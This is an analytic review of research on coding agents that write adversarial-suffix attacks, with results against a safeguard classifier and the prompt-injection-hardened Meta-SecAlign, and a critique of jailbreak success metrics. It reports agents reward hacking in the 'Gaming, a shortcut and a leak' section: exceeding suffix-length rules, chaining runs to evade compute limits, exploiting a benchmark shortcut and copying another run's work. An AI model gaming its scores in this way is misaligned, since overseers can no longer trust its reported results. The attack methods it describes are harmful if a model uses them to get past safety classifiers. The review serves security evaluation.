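Small differences in the table mean little because losses vary widely from one target to another, with standard deviations often above 1. The agent's lead on Gemma-7B could easily be chance, since version 82 had a loss of 2.33 and the best tuned method on that model had 2.44. The gaps on Qwen and Llama-3-8B are too large to dismiss as chance. All five models are small, with between two and eight billion weights, and date from 2023 or 2024, so the experiment does not establish that the same programs would search equally well on a much larger or more recent model.

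### What a loss of 0.26 means

In the revised version of *Claudini*, three other agents attempted the same task on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the results for each agent's best program and for one published method before and after tuning. The last column converts the test loss into a probability.

| Source of the algorithm | Training loss | Test loss | Typical probability of a target token |
|---|---|---|---|
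| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Published method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 | 0.09 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 | 0.03 |
| Published method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 | 0.02 |

The conversion assumes that the loss is an average over the ten target tokens. The formula in *Claudini* sums the token losses, but the algorithm descriptions in its appendix average them. The sizes of the reported losses also suggest an average. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 per token, or 108 summed over ten tokens. The weakest published methods, which barely improved on guessing or did worse, had losses between roughly 10 and 25.

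On that reading, a loss of 0.26 means that the model gives each target token a typical probability of $e^{-0.26}$, or about 0.77, given the earlier target tokens. The probability of producing all ten is then $e^{-2.6}$, or about 0.07. For the tuned method, with a loss of 2.45, the same calculation gives about one in 44 billion. Because the probabilities of the ten tokens multiply, a difference in loss that looks modest in the table can separate a fairly likely output from one that will practically never occur.

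The loss varied a lot between targets. For Claude's program, the standard deviation was 0.4, larger than the average loss. Since a loss can't be negative, the program must have forced some targets almost perfectly and done much worse on a few others. We therefore can't tell from the average how often the model would have produced all ten tokens.

### Differences between agents

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well, as the difference between 0.24 and 0.26 is tiny compared with the variation between targets. In separate runs, the two agents also arrived at the same algorithm with different settings. This makes it less likely that Claude's result was a fluke, and suggests that the algorithm was not very hard to find for an agent that started with the same collection of published attacks.

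GPT-5.5 did much worse, with a test loss of 2.10. The tuned method in the same table had a loss of 2.45, but another tuned method in the larger comparison had 2.24 on the same model. Because the standard deviations are well over 1, GPT-5.5's program and that second method are effectively equal. GPT-5.5 had also written a program with a test loss of only 0.04, but the team excluded it because it exploited a shortcut in the benchmark, and told the agent not to pursue that approach.

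GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did worse than the tuned method and only slightly better than the untuned one, so an agent in a loop is not guaranteed to beat ordinary tuning. GLM-5.1's training loss of 1.89 was close to the tuned method's 1.70, but its test loss was almost twice its training loss. GPT-5.5 and Claude also had test losses almost twice their training losses, although Claude's losses were so low that doubling them mattered much less.

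The results are too limited to rank the four models, because the team reports one main run per agent on this task, and another run might have gone better or worse. Some of the difference in results could also come from the software the agents used to edit and run code. Claude used Claude Code, GPT-5.5 used Codex and Kimi used OpenCode.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since used the loop with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to test their own defence against prompt injection in *Heads of Security*. They gave the model the best attack from *Claudini*, and it developed variants over 50 rounds. Several of these researchers had worked on *Claudini*, which argues that any new defence should at least survive attacks developed in this way. The variant the team selected succeeded on three of the six development examples. On 100 cases from each of two benchmarks, that variant needed about three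 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the defended model as against the undefended one. Fifty rounds is a fairly short run for this kind of test, since Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving on its best score after 80.

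## Results against safeguard models and hardened models

Forcing a model to output random strings tests how well an algorithm searches, but no developer defends a model against producing them. *Claudini* therefore also tests the agents' programs on two open-weight models with a security purpose. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is a safeguard model that checks text against a written policy. Meta-SecAlign is a hardened model, a general assistant trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads.

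### A classifier that reads the policy

OpenAI released GPT-OSS-Safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of text, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. The developer decides what to do with the verdict. A video game forum, for example, could use the model to find posts about cheating. A conventional safeguard model is trained on thousands of labelled examples without the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. With GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the developer only has to edit the policy.

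OpenAI had already built a similar tool, Safety Reasoner, for its own products, and trained it by rewarding labels that matched human experts' judgments. OpenAI also trains its main models to respond safely, and in areas such as biology it uses small, fast classifiers to select text for Safety Reasoner to review. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation.

The open classifier has less protection. It began as gpt-oss-20b, a general model with safety training, and OpenAI then trained it to follow the operator's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes jailbreak resistance as less important for this classifier than for a chatbot, because the company recommends the model for internal use only.

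When OpenAI tested the classifier as a chatbot anyway, it did slightly worse than gpt-oss-20b. On requests about non-violent crime with known jailbreaks added, 91.6% of its answers were safe, compared with 96.0% for gpt-oss-20b. In another test, a user tried to make each model output a phrase that the operator had forbidden. The classifier did not output the phrase 51% of the time, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b.

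The argument about internal use is not very reassuring, because an attacker only needs the safeguard model to read their text, and it reads what outsiders write even if it never chats with them. OpenAI's jailbreak tests also measured whether the model gave unsafe answers in a chat, whereas someone attacking a classifier wants it to return the wrong label.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B also makes mistakes when it isn't under attack. In OpenAI's hardest test, which required the model to label a text correctly under several policies at once, it succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% for gpt-oss-20b. On an older, easier set of texts, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B had an F1 score of 82.9%, a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

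### Misleading the classifier

The test requests came from *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a set of 179 examples according to its dataset page. The requests are unambiguously harmful, such as those for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *ClearHarm* found that attacks had more trouble getting harmful answers to these requests than to those in earlier collections such as StrongREJECT. The lack of ambiguity also helps when testing a classifier, because a verdict of "safe" is plainly wrong for every request in the set, while it might be defensible for a borderline one.

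The agent developed its attack programs on the safeguard model using a single query. The team then ran the programs on 40 other ClearHarm queries, searching for a new suffix for each query. An attack succeeded if the safeguard model classified a dangerous request as harmless. The best published method succeeded on 19 of the 40 queries (47.5%), while the best programs from two independent agent runs succeeded on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%).

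The programs evidently did not depend on the wording of the one query they were developed on, though they easily could have. The two runs finished only two queries apart, so the result doesn't rest on one lucky run. However, only the queries were held out, since the agent had worked on the same model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, throughout. The programs may exploit peculiarities of this classifier, and the test gives little indication of how well they would work against a different one.

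For a company that uses the model, the 47.5% may matter more than the 80%, because it means someone with a published method and no coding agent could get nearly half of these requests past the classifier.

*Claudini* calls this a jailbreak, but the classifier only judges requests, and the experiment produced no dangerous instructions. To get such instructions from a real service, an attacker would also need the main model to answer. The main model receives the same message, including the suffix, but there is no particular reason to expect a suffix tuned to mislead the classifier to make the main model comply. The attacker would also have to guess the company's policy, which is part of the classifier's input, because a suffix found with one policy might not work with another.

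Many services also check the main model's answer, which the attacker does not write. The suffixes in this test were mostly unreadable, so a filter for unreadable text would probably have caught many of them until attackers adapted.

These obstacles protect some services more than others. Misleading the classifier removes most of a service's protection if the main model seldom refuses dangerous requests, but only a second line of defence if the model refuses them reliably. The team tested neither arrangement, so the 80% measures only how often the classifier failed.

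### GCG against the general model

Tan and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B, the general model that the classifier is built on, in September 2025. They tried to make it give harmful answers, which is closer to what most people mean by a jailbreak.

They ran each attack ten times from different random starting points, so their success rates of 4% on ordinary harmful requests and 12% on requests for harmful code describe a typical single run. An attacker who could pick the best of ten would do better. In the examples they examined closely, the requests almost never succeeded without a suffix, so the suffixes were responsible for the successes, even though they seldom worked.

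The usual rule, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, was useless here because GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers and rarely uses such phrases while reasoning. Almost every reply would have counted as a success. GPT-4o judged the replies instead and also rated the severity of the harm. Its ratings were generally high in the ten attacks that Tan and colleagues illustrate. But the one coding reply they print opens with placeholders for the server address and password, so a model can evidently rate an answer as severe even when it would be of limited use to a criminal.

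Tan and colleagues suggest that the model was more vulnerable on coding requests because it often checks in its reasoning whether its answer is harmful, and harmful intent is harder to recognise in a program than in prose. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The two smaller models were also more vulnerable on coding requests, one by a few points and the other by more than 20.

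The agent does not account for the full twentyfold difference between the 4% for GCG and the 80% for the agent's program. The two attacks had different goals. Tan and colleagues needed a whole harmful answer, while the *Claudini* team needed a wrong verdict. The classifier had also been through further training, and the GCG searches were short. The best published method scored 47.5% in the *Claudini* test, so more than half of the gap was not due to the agent.

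### How Meta-SecAlign learns to ignore planted instructions

Meta-SecAlign is a defence against prompt injection. Its chat format has a separate place for untrusted material, such as an email or a web page, and the model should treat any instructions there as part of the material.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes how the developers train an ordinary assistant model using a collection of tasks, each consisting of an instruction and some material to work on. They plant one task in the material of another. For example, the first task might be to summarise an email and the planted one to write a poem about the sea. The original model does each task separately. Its summary of the clean email becomes the preferred answer, and its poem becomes the rejected answer. The developers then train the model to favour the summary over the poem when it receives the email with the planted instruction inside.

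The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Let $x$ be the contaminated input, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Let $\pi$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original. The loss for one example is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

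where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly changes from the original model count. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the poem. With $\beta = 1$, the bracket becomes $\log 4$, the sigmoid gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

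The developers put the planted task at a random position and have the model generate its own answers, both to avoid changes unrelated to security. If the planted task always came last, the model could learn to ignore the end of any document. If another model wrote the preferred answers, the training would also teach that model's style. The finished model takes no more compute to run than the original because all of the protection is in its weights.

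This kind of training makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions that resemble those in its training data. It provides no guarantee for other inputs, and the probability of obeying never reaches zero. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore still search for inputs that raise that probability again.

### Forcing a single word

*Claudini* tested this with 50 harmless instructions. The material for each instruction contained a planted request to output one fixed, harmless word, and the attack algorithm searched for tokens to add to the planted text. An attack succeeded if it made the model output that word. This is much easier to check than whether an answer is harmful, so judges have little room to disagree.

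The best agent-written programs succeeded in all 50 cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, while the best tuned version of a published method succeeded in 41 (82%). The agent-written programs had success rates of 84% and 92% against the 8-billion-parameter version.

The agents had developed these programs on other models and random strings, and had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or prompt injection. In the safeguard test, only the queries were new, so this test is better evidence that the algorithms are useful beyond the conditions in which they were developed.

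*Claudini* calls the development models "unrelated", which slightly overstates the difference. One of the programs that reached 100% was the 63rd from Claude's main run and, according to that run's schedule, the last one Claude wrote while working on Llama-2-7B. Meta-SecAlign builds on Llama 3, a newer generation of Meta's Llama models. Llama-2-7B and Meta-SecAlign still differ greatly in size and training, and Llama 2 had no training against planted instructions.

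The higher success rate on the larger model is surprising if larger models are harder to search, as Tan and colleagues suggested. One possible reason is that a more capable model follows instructions better, including planted ones. Another is that the team compressed the 70B model to four bits per weight to run it, but ran the smaller one at higher precision. Compression slightly changes how a model behaves and could have weakened the effect of the defensive training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

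Many of the suffixes for Meta-SecAlign contained fragments of readable instructions, whereas those for the safeguard model were mostly gibberish. The team cites earlier research that found that suffixes against hardened models tend to be more readable and to use fewer rare token sequences. If this pattern holds generally, filters for unreadable text will be less useful for models that already have some protection.

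Some of these suffixes might fail for an attacker who can only supply text, such as by planting it in a web page. The searches worked on token IDs, and the team gave the resulting tokens directly to the model. Converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, and the team acknowledges that this happens with some of its suffixes.

A real attacker would also want more than a forced word, such as getting an AI agent to send money or reveal a password. Such harmful actions usually require a longer and more exact output and may have to pass further checks, and the team did not test them. The results do show that Meta-SecAlign's training does not reliably keep planted instructions from taking effect when the attacker has the weights, which anyone can download. A well-tuned published method would have been enough to show this, since it succeeded in 41 of 50 cases.

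### Two sets of figures

The first version of *Claudini* gave quite different results from the later one, and both sets are still in circulation. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website has separate pages for the two versions' abstracts.

| Model | Best existing method, first version | Best agent-written method, first version | Best existing method, revised | Best agent-written method, revised |
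|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | at most 10% | 40% | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 56% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

Neither abstract gives a reason for the changes. On the safeguard model, the existing methods gained at least 37.5 percentage points and the agent's programs gained 40. If the team had only tuned the existing methods better, only their rate would have risen. The similar gains suggest that the test became easier for any attack, perhaps because the team changed its conditions. The team also appears to have rerun the agent on this model, in which case the 40% and the 80% come from different programs.

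Whether the agent's lead on the safeguard model shrank between the first version and the revision depends on the measure. Its best program succeeded at least four times as often as the best existing method in the first version, but only 1.7 times as often in the revision. The lead in percentage points hardly changed, going from at least 30 to 32.5. The lead grew in terms of the ratio of failure rates, because the agent's program failed on 60% of queries and the existing methods on at least 90% in the first version, compared with 20% and 52.5% in the revision.

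On Meta-SecAlign, the lead of the agent's programs over existing methods fell from 44 points to 18. The programs had already scored 100% in the first version, so if this test also became easier, only the existing methods could score higher. Better tuning of those methods could also explain the smaller lead, and would fit the team's argument that researchers often compare their attacks with poorly tuned older ones.

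In the first version, no existing method succeeded on more than 10% of these dangerous requests, so the classifier presumably caught at least 90% of them when there was no attack. Most of the later successes must therefore come from the attacks rather than from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, unless the revised test used a setup in which the classifier was much weaker to begin with.

### Transfer to closed models

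The agents' programs need gradients, so only the company that owns a closed model can run them on it. An outsider could run them on an open model and send the resulting suffixes to the closed one, but *Claudini* tests only open-weight models. It describes its methods as generalising to Meta-SecAlign because the same algorithm found new suffixes when given that model's weights. This does not show that any of the suffixes would work on a closed model.

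The highest success rates reported for transferred suffixes come from the earliest work. In 2023, GCG reached up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A year later, the AmpleGCG generators stayed below 20% on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, even with hundreds of attempts per request.

These studies differ in their suffixes, judges and requests, so the figures do not form a proper time series. However, the decline is more convincing because the later rates were far lower despite hundreds of attempts per request, which should have raised them.

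By 2026 the results were mixed. SALSA did about twice as well on GPT-4o as AmpleGCG-Plus, so better suffixes can apparently regain some of the lost effectiveness, but GPT-4o was two years old by then. In a 2026 study of prompt injection on eight models, GCG suffixes failed to transfer between model families. AutoInject's suffixes transferred to Gemini-2.5-Flash far better on one set of tasks than on another, so a single transfer rate can be misleading even for one pair of models.

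Newer evidence on closed models comes from other kinds of attack. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research organisation that published ClearHarm, tested four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak.

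FAR.AI's test did not measure whether white-box suffixes transfer, but its results help show how much transfer would matter. An attacker would gain little from running a suffix search on an open model to target the two weaker models, because easier attacks already work on them. A suffix that transferred to the two stronger models would be valuable, but in the 2026 injection study, transfer was least likely on frontier models.

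## What the agents added: ablations and records of their work

The coding agents in *Claudini* started with working code for more than 30 published attacks, so their success may owe a lot to the people who invented those attacks. To investigate this, the team reran two agents without most of the starting code. It also traced how Claude's programs developed from one version to the next.

### Starting from GCG alone

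In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Here they removed the library of earlier attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 repeated the random-token task with only GCG to start from. The table shows their best training losses and the probability each implies for a typical target token.

| Agent | Loss with full library | Probability | Loss with GCG only | Probability |
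|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 6.03 | 0.002 |

Both agents did far worse without the library. Claude's loss was 2.12, while the best published method reached 1.41 on the training targets after ordinary tuning, so Claude needed the library to beat that method.

Claude still improved GCG considerably. With the full library, its loss was about twice as high on the held-out targets as on the training targets. If that ratio held here, its program would have a held-out loss of about 4.2, compared with 5.32 for tuned GCG. GPT-5.5's training loss of 6.03 is worse than tuned GCG's held-out loss, even though training losses tend to be lower. Optuna apparently improved GCG more by adjusting its settings than GPT-5.5 did by rewriting its code.

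The ablation removed files, but the agents kept whatever they had learned about these attacks in training. Of the 33 methods, 24 date from 2024 or earlier, so both models had probably seen many of them. The agents may therefore depend on human work more than the table shows. GPT-5.5 may also have declined because its run without the library was smaller, using 154 million tokens instead of 260 million and about 4.5 minutes per experiment instead of 19.

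A collection of earlier work does not always help this much. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents six machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images and forecasting time series, with and without a set of relevant papers and code. The agents did better with this material in 20 of 36 comparisons, worse in 15 and the same in one, but they opened only 5.4% of it. In *Claudini*, the earlier attacks came as working programs with their scores listed, so an agent could see at once which were worth building on. That may explain the difference, though neither study tested it.

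### Recombination, tuning and a few new ideas

Claude's main run on random targets reached 124 versions. At least 87 of them changed only the numerical settings of an earlier program. The others changed how the search works, often by merging parts of published methods. Many of these larger changes failed, and six of those the team lists had losses above 8, no better than GCG with its default settings. Claude later merged one of the six with a more successful program, starting the line that led to version 82.

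The biggest improvements came early. Claude's first version had a training loss of 5.24, which fell to 0.54 by version 15 and 0.12 by version 82. Little of the progress after version 15 carried over to held-out targets, where the average loss over five models was 1.88 for version 15 and 1.85 for version 82.

The first run against the safeguard model followed a similar course. Claude's best program based on a single published method had a loss of 4.19. Merging two methods and tuning the result lowered the loss to 1.84, and further changes lowered it to 1.19.

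The team found most of the originality in Claude's ways of escaping poor solutions. A search can get stuck on a suffix that no small change improves, even though much better suffixes exist. After tuning stopped helping, Claude wrote programs that disturb a stuck search and let it continue. The idea is old in optimisation, and these programs did not reach the lowest loss in either run. The best one had a loss of 0.37 on random targets, compared with 0.12 for the tuned combination of known methods, and 2.13 on the safeguard model, compared with 1.19. The team does credit the best program from each of its two safeguard runs with a new modification, but it is unclear how much these modifications contributed.

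Agents behave much the same way in other kinds of research. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models each attempt 36 engineering and machine-learning tasks three times, then examined each model's best attempt at each task. Of these 252 solutions, 111 added known techniques to a standard approach, and only three contained an approach that the researchers accepted as new.

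Yang and colleagues divided the human-designed methods for each of their tasks into modules and listed the options people had used for each module. They found that 96.8% of the agents' methods fitted this scheme. This somewhat understates the agents' originality, because a method still counted as fitting if it used a new option for an existing module. But only 4.7% of the individual choices were new in that way, and none of the 23 methods outside the scheme ranked in the top quarter for its task.

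On this evidence, the agents in *Claudini* improved existing attacks and invented very little. This should not reassure defenders much, because an attack that combined known parts succeeded in all 50 cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B.

### Gaming, a shortcut and a leak

Claude's first run against the safeguard model produced 189 versions. Claude reached its best loss without gaming the score at version 33, and about 60 further versions failed to improve on it. From about version 95, Claude turned to reward hacking, which means improving a score by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and started new runs from the best suffix of an earlier run.

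The last of these tricks brought the reported loss down to 0.03. It gets around the limit on computation because a chain of runs that each continue the previous one is a single long search. The resulting suffix is also tailored to the one request that Claude was training on. The gamed versions brought no benefit on held-out requests, so Claude spent about half of the run lowering a meaningless loss.

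GPT-5.5's shortcut on the random-token task was harder to catch because the program also reached a low loss on held-out targets, which came from the same benchmark and were open to the same shortcut. A different task, attacking Meta-SecAlign, exposed the shortcut, because the program did worse there than a tuned published method.

In another case, an agent drew on solutions from a concurrent run. The published set-up makes this easy because all runs share a results folder and the agent can read programs from other runs. An agent that copies can appear to have succeeded independently, which would make any comparison between agents unreliable.

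Reward hacking is fairly common in this kind of work. In *Beyond Final Scores*, 16 of the 252 solutions exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, five times the number that contained a new approach. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16, more than a fifth of its 36 solutions.

Clear instructions seem to help. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. They also tested whether language models can find hacks by reading the full log of an agent's work. They collected 169 logs that contained hacks, most of which they had inserted themselves. A typical log had 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of about 65 out of 100 at identifying the hacking commands. Such a monitor would miss many hacks, so a team using one would still need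 held-out cases and, as GPT-5.5's shortcut shows, a second task.

### Where people stepped in

The agent worked alone within each round, but people had more influence over the run as a whole. The team twice moved Claude to a new target model when progress had stalled, to get programs that would work on more than one model. The team also steered GPT-5.5 away from the shortcut, decided which versions counted as reward hacking, and left those out of the results.

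The moves between models may not have mattered much. Version 15 came before the first move, and its average held-out loss was already almost as low as Claude's best. But the program that succeeded in every case against Meta-SecAlign-70B came later, so the average may not reflect all of the benefit.

More specific help can make a large difference. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, an agent designed tests meant to be hard for other agents, so lower scores were better. After five rounds it had stalled, and one of the agents taking the tests still scored above 92 out of 100. The researchers then split the run into two copies. One received three instructions from a person about how to build the tests, and the score eventually fell to 64. The other continued without help, and the score fell only to 88. This was a single run on a different kind of problem, but it compared the same agent with and without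 advice from the same starting point.

The agents in *Claudini* programmed and ran experiments autonomously, but calling the whole project autonomous is misleading because people chose the problem and decided which results to believe. If people had not judged the results, *Claudini* would have reported a loss of 0.04 from GPT-5.5 as its best result on random targets.

### Whether the results are a lower bound

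*Claudini* acknowledges that it observed no fundamentally new algorithm, but argues that its results are a lower bound on what research agents can do. Recombining known ideas was enough to beat the published methods, even though the agents could learn about an idea only by running a complete attack and reading the result. A human researcher would also try out half-formed ideas, look at where a search goes wrong and gradually develop an intuition for the problem. The paper suggests that agents able to work this way might come up with decidedly new methods.

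This is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible. An agent wrote these programs, so agents can do at least this well, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.6. Language models have also produced new results elsewhere. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. A lack of new ideas in one loop is therefore weak evidence of a limit on the models themselves.

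The evidence that the set-up held the agents back is mixed. *Beyond Final Scores* tested three models with different software for editing and running code, and the best of three attempts changed by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these were all ordinary coding tools, and the experiment did not test the freer style of work that the *Claudini* team has in mind. The same researchers also had a model revise the agent's standing instructions to make the agent consider a larger change of approach when progress stalled. On one task, this prompted a change that raised the score from about 0.37 to 0.68. The revised instructions also helped on similar tasks, but did not clearly help on unrelated ones.

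The lower bound also depends on the library of human-made methods. Claude reached a loss of 0.12 when it could draw on 33 earlier methods, and 2.12 when it had only one. The 0.12 result shows what an agent can do on a problem that people have worked on for years. It is a poor guide to how an agent would do on a new kind of attack with no existing literature, where even the 2.12 result might be too optimistic.

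Another difficulty is the small number of runs. One good run shows that agents can do something, but it doesn't guarantee how well the next run will do. GLM-5.1 failed to beat a tuned published method on the same task. *Beyond Final Scores* reports a gap between the strongest and weakest models of 0.237 for the average of three attempts, but only 0.122 for the best of three. The weaker models could often find good solutions but did so less reliably. A defence might therefore pass a test against a coding agent only because the agent had a bad run.

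The team believes Claude and Kimi K2.6 found their shared algorithm independently. If so, the library may lead any capable agent to the same combination. The two agents' held-out losses of about 0.25 on Qwen may then be close to the best this set-up can produce, and further runs would mostly produce the same program, but two runs are too few to tell.

Some evidence suggests that agents do better when they explore more widely. Zhao and colleagues had six models improve a program that trains a small language model, with 100 rounds each. The models that tried more new combinations of variables tended to make more progress, with a correlation of 0.79. GPT-5.5 explored least, and in 64 rounds it changed the same variables as in the round before. That would fit its weak results in *Claudini*. But a correlation across six models on one task could easily be due to chance. Rounds that tried a new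 combination made up 37% of all rounds and accounted for 63% of the total improvement, but new combinations are easiest to find early in a run, when there is the most left to improve.

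## How attack success is measured and how far the figures can be trusted

An attack success rate (ASR) is only a fraction, but it is difficult to decide what to attack, how hard to try and what counts as a success. Researchers make these decisions differently and often leave some out of their reports, so two ASRs for the same attack may not measure the same thing.

### The choices behind one figure

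*Claudini* reports an 80% attack success rate against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, or 32 of 40 dangerous queries from ClearHarm. The team attacked a copy of the model whose weights were compressed to four bits each. Each search could use 300 times as much computation as the agent's searches used during development. For each query, the team tried one suffix and looked at one reply, which the model generated by always picking the most probable token.

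An attack counted as successful if the model's verdict was "harmless". A simple program can check this, which avoids arguments about whether a long answer was really harmful. But other choices in the test still affect the score. The results table in the revised paper gives 75% for the best program from the agent's first run, while the appendix gives the same program 40%, the best score in the paper's first version. Apparently the test conditions changed enough to nearly double the score of an unchanged program.

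Results for GCG vary even more. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists five published ASRs for GCG on Llama-2-7B, all measured with requests from AdvBench, which was released with the original GCG paper. Zou and colleagues reported 88% in that paper. Later papers reported 68% (Guo and colleagues, 2024), 43% (Liu and colleagues, 2024), 33% (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) and 23.7% (Paulus and colleagues, 2025).

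Randomness in the search can explain only a small part of the spread, although Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think it is probably the cause. Good and bad luck in separate searches largely cancel out over many requests. With 100 requests and a true rate of 50%, chance would rarely move the result by more than ten points in either direction. The teams must therefore have run different experiments under the same name.

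Reported results for GCG also vary widely on newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that GCG did little better on that model than sending the requests with no attack, though they suspect that their version may have stopped some searches too early. *From Stories to Features* reported a 38% success rate for one GCG suffix on the same model, and another team measured between 71% and 85%.

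### Details of the implementation

The 71% to 85% comes from Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, first released in March 2025. They also found that omitting a single token can lower the ASR. Llama 2 begins every reply with a white-space token, which the usual software does not add to the target text automatically. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, the ASR was 91% with the token added to the target text and 63% without it.

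If the target text leaves out the white-space token, it doesn't match what the model is about to write, and the search wastes effort making that token less likely. The mistake is easy to miss because the program doesn't crash and the token usually disappears when the software converts the output to text. A difference of 28 requests in 100 is far too large to be chance, and someone who made this mistake would have concluded that Llama 2 was much safer than it was.

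In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, Beyer and colleagues varied the chat formatting, the rule for which tokens the search may use, and the numerical precision of the weights. A careful researcher might choose any of these settings, yet the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Some of that range may be due to chance, since these are the highest and lowest of five results on 100 requests. A sixth run, without the system message that normally comes before a conversation, had an ASR of 47%.

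Other errors make attacks look more effective than they are. Beyer and colleagues found that popular implementations of GCG sometimes accept token sequences that no typed message could produce. These count as successes in an experiment, but an attacker who can only send text could not use them.

The amount of computation also differs between studies. With its usual settings, GCG needs about 256,000 runs of the target model for each request, and papers tend to report whatever setting gave the highest ASR. Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should hold either the amount of computation or the ASR fixed when they compare attacks. *Claudini* holds the amount of computation fixed.

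### Judges that disagree

A rule that only checks for stock refusal phrases can mistake a refusal for a jailbreak. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and instead wrote a warning to parents to keep detergent away from children. The rule counted this as a jailbreak because the warning contained no stock refusal phrase.

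Language models make other mistakes as judges. Davis and colleagues ran four attacks on Qwen2-7B-Instruct using 50 AdvBench requests, with three small language models as judges. I-GCG and SlotGCG are white-box methods derived from GCG. In PAIR, an attacker model revises its prompt after each reply, and PAP rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive. The first three columns of results give the ASR when the judge gave only a yes-or-no answer on whether the reply complied.

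| Attack | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Attack's original evaluator | Reconstruction method, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 6% | 10% | 88% | 78% | 36–48% |
| SlotGCG | 4% | 12% | 78% | 74% | 42–70% |
| PAIR | 8% | 68% | 84% | 94% | 64–86% |
| PAP | 0% | 2% | 64% | 46% | 18–34% |

I-GCG's attack success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge. Scoring explains only part of this gap, because each attack also used the judge while running, so the figures for each judge come from a separate run. A lenient judge may have ended some searches before they found anything that worked.

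However, the judges also did badly on replies that people had already labelled. Davis and colleagues used 596 replies from HarmBench, 270 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks. On average, Qwen identified about four of the 270 and Ministral about nine. The 6% and 10% for I-GCG therefore come from judges that hardly ever classed a reply as a successful jailbreak. Gemma identified 158, but also flagged 59 of the 326 failed attempts.

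Gemma's 88% looks wrong too. Gemma recognised only 59% of the real successes in the labelled set. At that rate, I-GCG would have scored about 59% even if every attack had succeeded. Gemma's error rates must have been different on the I-GCG replies, so researchers can't reliably correct a judge's result with error rates measured on other replies.

The last column of the table uses a different method, proposed by Davis and colleagues. A language model is given only the reply and infers what request it would answer, ignoring anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. A separate call writes decoy requests that differ slightly from the original. The model then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and decides which, if either, asks for the same thing as the original. The attack counts as successful if the model picks the reconstruction in most of these comparisons. This narrowed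 the range for I-GCG from 82 points to 12, but the method missed between 78 and 166 of the 270 real jailbreaks in the labelled HarmBench replies, depending on the judge. The true rate for I-GCG is therefore probably higher than the 36% to 48% in the table, but without human labels nobody knows by how much.

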